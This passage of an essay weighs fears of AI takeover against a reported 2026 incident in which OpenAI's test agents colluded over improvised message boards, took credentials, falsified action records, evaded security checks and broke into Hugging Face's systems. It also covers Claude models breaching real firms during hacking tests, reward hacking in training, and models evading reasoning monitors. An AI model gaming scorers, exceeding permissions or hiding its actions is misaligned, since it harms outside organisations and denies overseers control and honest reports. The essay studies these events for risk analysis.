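| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting hold of infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

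The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The credentials in the third row matter more to the theory of instrumental convergence, because credentials are useful for many purposes and agents often sought them without a clear idea of how they would help.

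The agents called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen a calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would then fail it whatever it did. Organisers asked poisoned agents, and agents that had nearly used up their budgets, to try experiments that could wreck their runs. One of them was allowed to run such an experiment if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead. This looks nothing like a survival instinct, but it fits Russell's coffee example quite well, since a robot that can no longer fetch the coffee has no reason to stop anyone switching it off.

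The coffee example doesn't explain why agents made these sacrifices for one another. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through a tool it gave them, and it thinks they kept the habit when they improvised their own channels.

### Whether they knew

Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents acted on their concerns. One called the activity malicious and stayed out, another held back from commands that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

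Of the 533 agents that were already on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. This is close to a direct measure of propensity, because all of them had the opportunity and most had the skill. But they aren't a representative sample of OpenAI's agents, since most of those on the board had gone there to find ways to cheat.

Provine thought that Machiavellian robots with an urge to reproduce were a long way off. The agents were somewhat Machiavellian. They gave harmful changes to Hugging Face's code bland labels such as "isolated diagnostics", pressured reluctant colleagues, and worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials. But nearly all of this deception was aimed at the scorer and at automatic security checks. Wijk et al. found only rare and weak signs that the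 agents intended to deceive people, and they describe nothing that resembles an urge to reproduce.

### Four warnings

Provine saw no sign in 2015 that people would have trouble controlling machines. OpenAI had several such signs before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
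| About 26 May | Agents in training were leaving each other notes and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know how significant the notes were |
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents that were using the software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run needn't be stopped |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the service and overloaded it | Staff took it offline, fixed the flaw, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
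| 19 July | Agents were behaving suspiciously inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The early July fix lasted about a day. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages, and then another route to the internet.

The attack ended a week before OpenAI realised, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement,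 but still didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

By then, agents from a different internal model had found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. The agents also gained full control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research systems.

All four links were present to some degree. The agents were able to do serious harm. Their goal was to get a passing score by any means, which conflicted with OpenAI's wish for an honest measurement and Hugging Face's wish to keep its data private. They acted on that goal, and nobody stopped them for several days.

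It is less clear that this was fully a clash, because a clash also involves resisting correction. The agents evaded security checks, which is resistance of a kind. But when Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited. The fourth link failed mainly because people didn't know what was happening or didn't think it was serious. They could have ended the run on 27 June, and no machine prevented them.

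Better procedures would help with that, but the volume of activity is a harder problem, because people can hardly control machines by themselves if they need other machines to tell them what happened. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Sol had itself played a minor role in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it didn't say clearly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

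### Three more break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The tests were meant to run in fictional environments, but somebody had set them up wrongly.

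All three models assumed they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. This weakens the second link. A model that attacks a company it believes is imaginary, in an exercise that calls for attacks, isn't knowingly working against anybody. The result is closer to an accident than a clash. But Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The excuse is weaker for any model that continued after that point.

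Such cases were rare and easy to miss. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that only six were affected, about one in 23,500. Anthropic didn't find the earliest case, from April, until about three months later, and State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything.

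The UK's AI Security Institute found a higher rate in August. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) where agents had live internet access. An unsanctioned action can be much less serious than breaking into a company, so the higher rate doesn't mean these agents behaved thousands of times worse than Anthropic's. The count shows that the agents could and did act without permission, but not how far their goals conflicted with anyone's.

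OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The individual parts aren't rare, though the combination may be. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. That correction means that the agents in the July attack were not responsible for those incidents, but also that there were more cases.

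### Harm without hostility

These events can be read in a fairly reassuring way. The companies had told these agents to hack. OpenAI had also removed safeguards, and many of its agents had impossible tasks and plenty of time. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The agents also don't seem to have meant anyone harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". People eventually shut the agents out and repaired the damage.

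Most of this is true, but the lack of hostility isn't evidence against Omohundro and Russell's theory, which doesn't depend on hostility. In July, an AI system disabled its safeguards to pass a test, which answers Pinker's question about why a system would want to do so.

There was less support for the theory's more alarming predictions. The agents gathered credentials and computing resources, but they gave up their own runs quite readily, made little effort to deceive the people in charge, and showed no sign of seeking control over anything unrelated to the test. In Thorstad's terms, they pursued some power, but nothing close to control of humanity's future. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

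The hundredfold reduction is good news, but it may help less when agents can communicate. As a made-up example, if 5% of 20,000 agents would break into outside systems, the reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to 10. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and one agent found credentials that hundreds of others could then use. Ten agents might be enough to draw in others, unless the same instructions also made the rest refuse to join.

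### Whether competence was to blame

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, but it had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work well with others. This suggests that training mattered more than general ability. However, we can't tell which model was more inclined to misbehave without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

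Persistence is a kind of competence that customers pay for. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. This may be partly because they had more time in which to do it. If an agent had a 1% chance of exceeding its permissions in any given hour, it would do so in about 10% of ten-hour runs and 63% of hundred-hour runs. Agents that can work for longer could therefore cause more incidents even if they behaved no worse in any given hour.

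But inclinations seem to have changed too. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model and found that cheating and probing of systems outside the task had both become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's training rewarded a model for breaking into things, although nobody there had "hardwired" a wish to do so, to use LeCun's word.

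This is evidence that the second and third links can strengthen along with the first, at least under a training method that rewards success and doesn't always detect how a model achieved it. The evidence comes from one company's review of one family of models and doesn't show that a more careful method would have the same effect.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Its incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to a summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

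These pauses support Provine's side of the argument. The companies gave up valuable work to regain control, and there is no report that any model tried to prevent it. LeCun's remark that people can simply change or stop a misbehaving machine was correct here, once they knew it was misbehaving.

The pauses are weaker evidence about machines that would object to being shut down. Most of the agents had a test to finish and no reason to expect a shutdown, so the pauses didn't show what a model would do if it expected one and had something to lose. An earlier pause is also less encouraging. OpenAI halted some of its tests in the first week of July, used the time to fix the flaw it knew about, and restarted two days later, but it hadn't yet understood that the agents were working together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the runs it then launched.

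Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent escapes. If so, people will have to rely more on noticing escapes early and stopping the right models. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running.

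## How much fear is justified

If nobody could find out what a machine is inclined to do, its competence alone would justify fear. Scholars of international politics have debated the same idea about states since the Cold War.

### Capability times intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat a state perceives is its estimate of a rival's capability multiplied by its estimate of the rival's intent. If either estimate is zero, so is the perceived threat. France has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Britain's main cities, but few people in Britain worry about this, because they put France's intent to attack at about zero. Provine's conclusion fits this formula. Rising machine competence increases estimated capability, but the perceived threat stays small as long as estimated intent is tiny.

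Researchers who model arms races also came to include intent alongside capability. As Saperstein (1994) explains in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, the usual models tracked the growth of military capability and couldn't represent the step from a competitive peace to a shooting war. Later models added how friendly or hostile nations were to each other and treated this as their intent.

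Offensive realists, who think great powers can never feel safe enough to stop seeking power, reply that a state can't rely on its estimate of a rival's intentions. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argues that no government can be certain what another wants, that a friendly government may turn hostile later, and that no higher authority will protect a state if that happens. A prudent state therefore has to fear what its rivals can do.

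This argument is weaker for machines. Britain can't train the French government, run thousands of copies of it through staged crises, or read its reasoning as it decides. Developers can do all of this with a model and withdraw it if they dislike the results. But their view of its intent is far from perfect. Some models write that they suspect they are being tested, and OpenAI found that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good record may belong to a model no longer in use.

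When a machine's intent is uncertain, greater competence can justify much more checking even if it makes hostility no more likely. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system would do as much damage as it could. If it could do £1 million of damage, the expected loss is £10,000. If a more capable version could do £1 billion, the expected loss is £10 million, although the developer still puts the chance at 1%. An inspection that halved that chance would be worth £5,000 for the first system and £5 million for the second.

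People also control a machine's capability, while states can rarely control a rival's. If people can't estimate a machine's intent well enough, they can delay making it more capable until they can.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put numbers on the whole chain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. By an existential catastrophe he meant, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises above it are true:

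| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
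| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise relies on the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

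Provine's side can accept a lot of this. If competence affects only the first premise, the most it can do is make that premise certain, which raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%. The result changes much more if competence also affects the later premises. The changes to the third, fourth and fifth premises below are made up:

| What rising competence does | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Makes the first premise certain and changes nothing else | 7.9% |
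| Also raises the third premise to 60%, the fourth to 80% and the fifth to 60% | 21.9% |
| Makes the first premise certain but lowers the third to 20%, because capable models help developers train safer ones | 4.0% |

The last row is lower than Carlsmith's original figure, even though in that row the powerful machines are certain to be possible. So we can't tell from faster progress in AI alone whether the danger has grown. Faster progress alone can't explain his later estimate either. Adding his extra two points to the 7.9% in the first row gives 9.9%, still just under 10%, so if he kept the same structure, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other premises.

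He didn't want anyone to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

One objection to this method is that it invites what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to call any single claim nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total too much. Someone who gives ten premises 90% each and multiplies them gets about 35%, even if the evidence makes every premise nearly certain.

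People may also judge a premise without fully imagining that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, is about a world where misaligned machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give the premise too low a probability. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk.

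Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but he replies that a short argument has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong, and some events really do need many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He then restated the argument as reasons to expect things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

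This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer he had reached with six premises, and he says himself that it probably does little to remove the bias. Giving the short and long versions to different groups of people who hadn't seen either would be more informative. He also says his figure might be too high, because detailed stories about the future are usually wrong and the people he discusses the subject with most mostly worry about it already.

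Pinker applies the same method to a different danger, a human villain who releases an army of robots. He points out that the villain would need a taste for mass murder, technical brilliance, loyal and competent accomplices, and a lot of luck, and concludes that there are more pressing things to worry about. If long chains of conditions make the risk Carlsmith describes look too small, they do the same to the risk Pinker describes.

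### What experts and the public say

Surveys of experts give figures not far from Carlsmith's, but the answers depend a lot on the question. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

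The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps mentioning lost control made the danger easier to picture. Whatever the reason, changing the wording doubled the median, so neither figure can be very precise. The second question is more relevant to a clash, though people could also lose control of machines that never resisted them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought experts together with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading the other side, barely narrowed the gap. The question covered every route from AI to extinction, including a person using AI to make a plague, so the figures for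 a clash should be lower. But the question left out futures in which people survive without any power, which Carlsmith's estimate includes.

Polls of the public tend to be vaguer. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear a robot uprising would give the same answer, so the poll doesn't show how many expect machines to turn on them.

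All three surveys took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

### Is the fear wasted?

Pinker wrote in 2015 that fears of computers running amok were "a waste of emotional energy". He expected the danger to turn out more like the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project. The Y2K bug was a flaw in how older programs stored dates, and many people feared it would make computers fail at the start of 2000. Little went wrong that January, but the comparison doesn't clearly support his view, since programmers had spent years finding and fixing the flaw, partly because people were worried. Commentators still disagree about how much of that work was necessary.

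Pinker doesn't oppose precautions, but he thought they required only the common sense that engineers apply to table saws and space heaters. That common sense is harder to take for granted now that he considers companies' releases reckless.

LeCun and Zador have a different complaint, that fear of a machine takeover distracts people from nearer harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some of the harms critics have in mind, including biased algorithms, lost jobs and damage to the environment. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed each group a different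 portrayal of AI, then compared how much the groups worried about AI's various risks.

People who had read dramatic warnings stayed just as concerned about present problems. Across the experiments, participants worried more about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted a result that suited the pessimists, since she called their scenario "sci-fi doom" in a post announcing the paper (quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*).

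This is good evidence against the claim that a frightening story pushes other worries out of a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because an experiment on readers can't measure competition for time and money. A parliamentary committee has limited time, and a foundation that spends its money on takeover scenarios can't also spend it on the problem of biased hiring software.

Fear of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built around existential risk haven't produced lasting public involvement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a campaigner who thinks a clash is the worst danger might still do better to talk about those subjects instead.

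### Paranoia and precaution

Whether a precaution is sensible depends on how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and what it would take to guard against it. A person can fit a smoke alarm without believing that the house is about to burn down. Paranoia, in the ordinary sense, is a conviction that someone means harm, held regardless of the evidence.

Justified fear and paranoia differ in how people react when a model behaves well. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly hostile, and that a hostile model would pass a given test 80% of the time, while a harmless one would always pass. After one pass, the tester should lower the 10% to about 8%, and after ten passes to about 1%, if the tests are independent of each other. If a hostile model could recognise every test and always passed, the passes would provide no evidence and the tester should stay at 10%.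 No number of passes should raise the figure, so it is paranoid to become more suspicious each time a model behaves well on the grounds that only a cunning machine would do so.

Precaution can be sensible even if the sceptics are right about the odds. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, which, with 8 billion people alive, means an expected loss of about 30 million lives. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 3 million lives in expectation.

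But precautions can also lead to deaths. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose the precaution is a one-year delay in AI. If the medical advances from AI would save a million people a year, the delay is worth it, because it saves 3 million lives and loses 1 million. If they would save 5 million a year, it isn't, at least if only people alive today count. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing. None of these figures is reliable enough to settle the matter, and a very small probability of an enormous loss can be used to justify almost any precaution. Still, a person can take either side of these questions about losses and odds without being paranoid.

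### The case for slowing down

Carlsmith gave his fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster and thought people might respond to them. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a warning shot, and much of the response so far has been calls to slow down.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and says OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the statement. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international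 coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

They want government help because each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, which also leads both sides to attack in Goldstein and Salib's example. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

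Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He argued that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

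This is Singer's formula with intent held constant and capability rising. It assumes developers don't fix the existing misalignment, which is why Amodei wants to give them more time to do so. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

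Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The same point applies to Carlsmith's percentages, which reflect what he expects people to do and could fall if they acted differently.

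By then Anthropic had acted too. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

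Some people think this is too little. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, then resume slowly if China refuses. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute goes further than either, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the statement has over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

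### Objections to a slowdown

Some critics of Amodei's plan still think the danger is real. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't check that the delay took place. The blogger does believe that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

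These objections make the delay weaker evidence of what Anthropic is willing to give up, but they don't show that the danger is small, because a company can profit from a true warning.

Others reject the slowdown itself. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump turned the proposal down because "whoever wins AI wins". China's government dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

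Both governments are worried mainly about each other. Amodei shares some of that worry, and he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement to slow down could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Mearsheimer's argument applies better to the two governments than to the machines, because neither government can retrain the other or test copies of it, as people can with machines.
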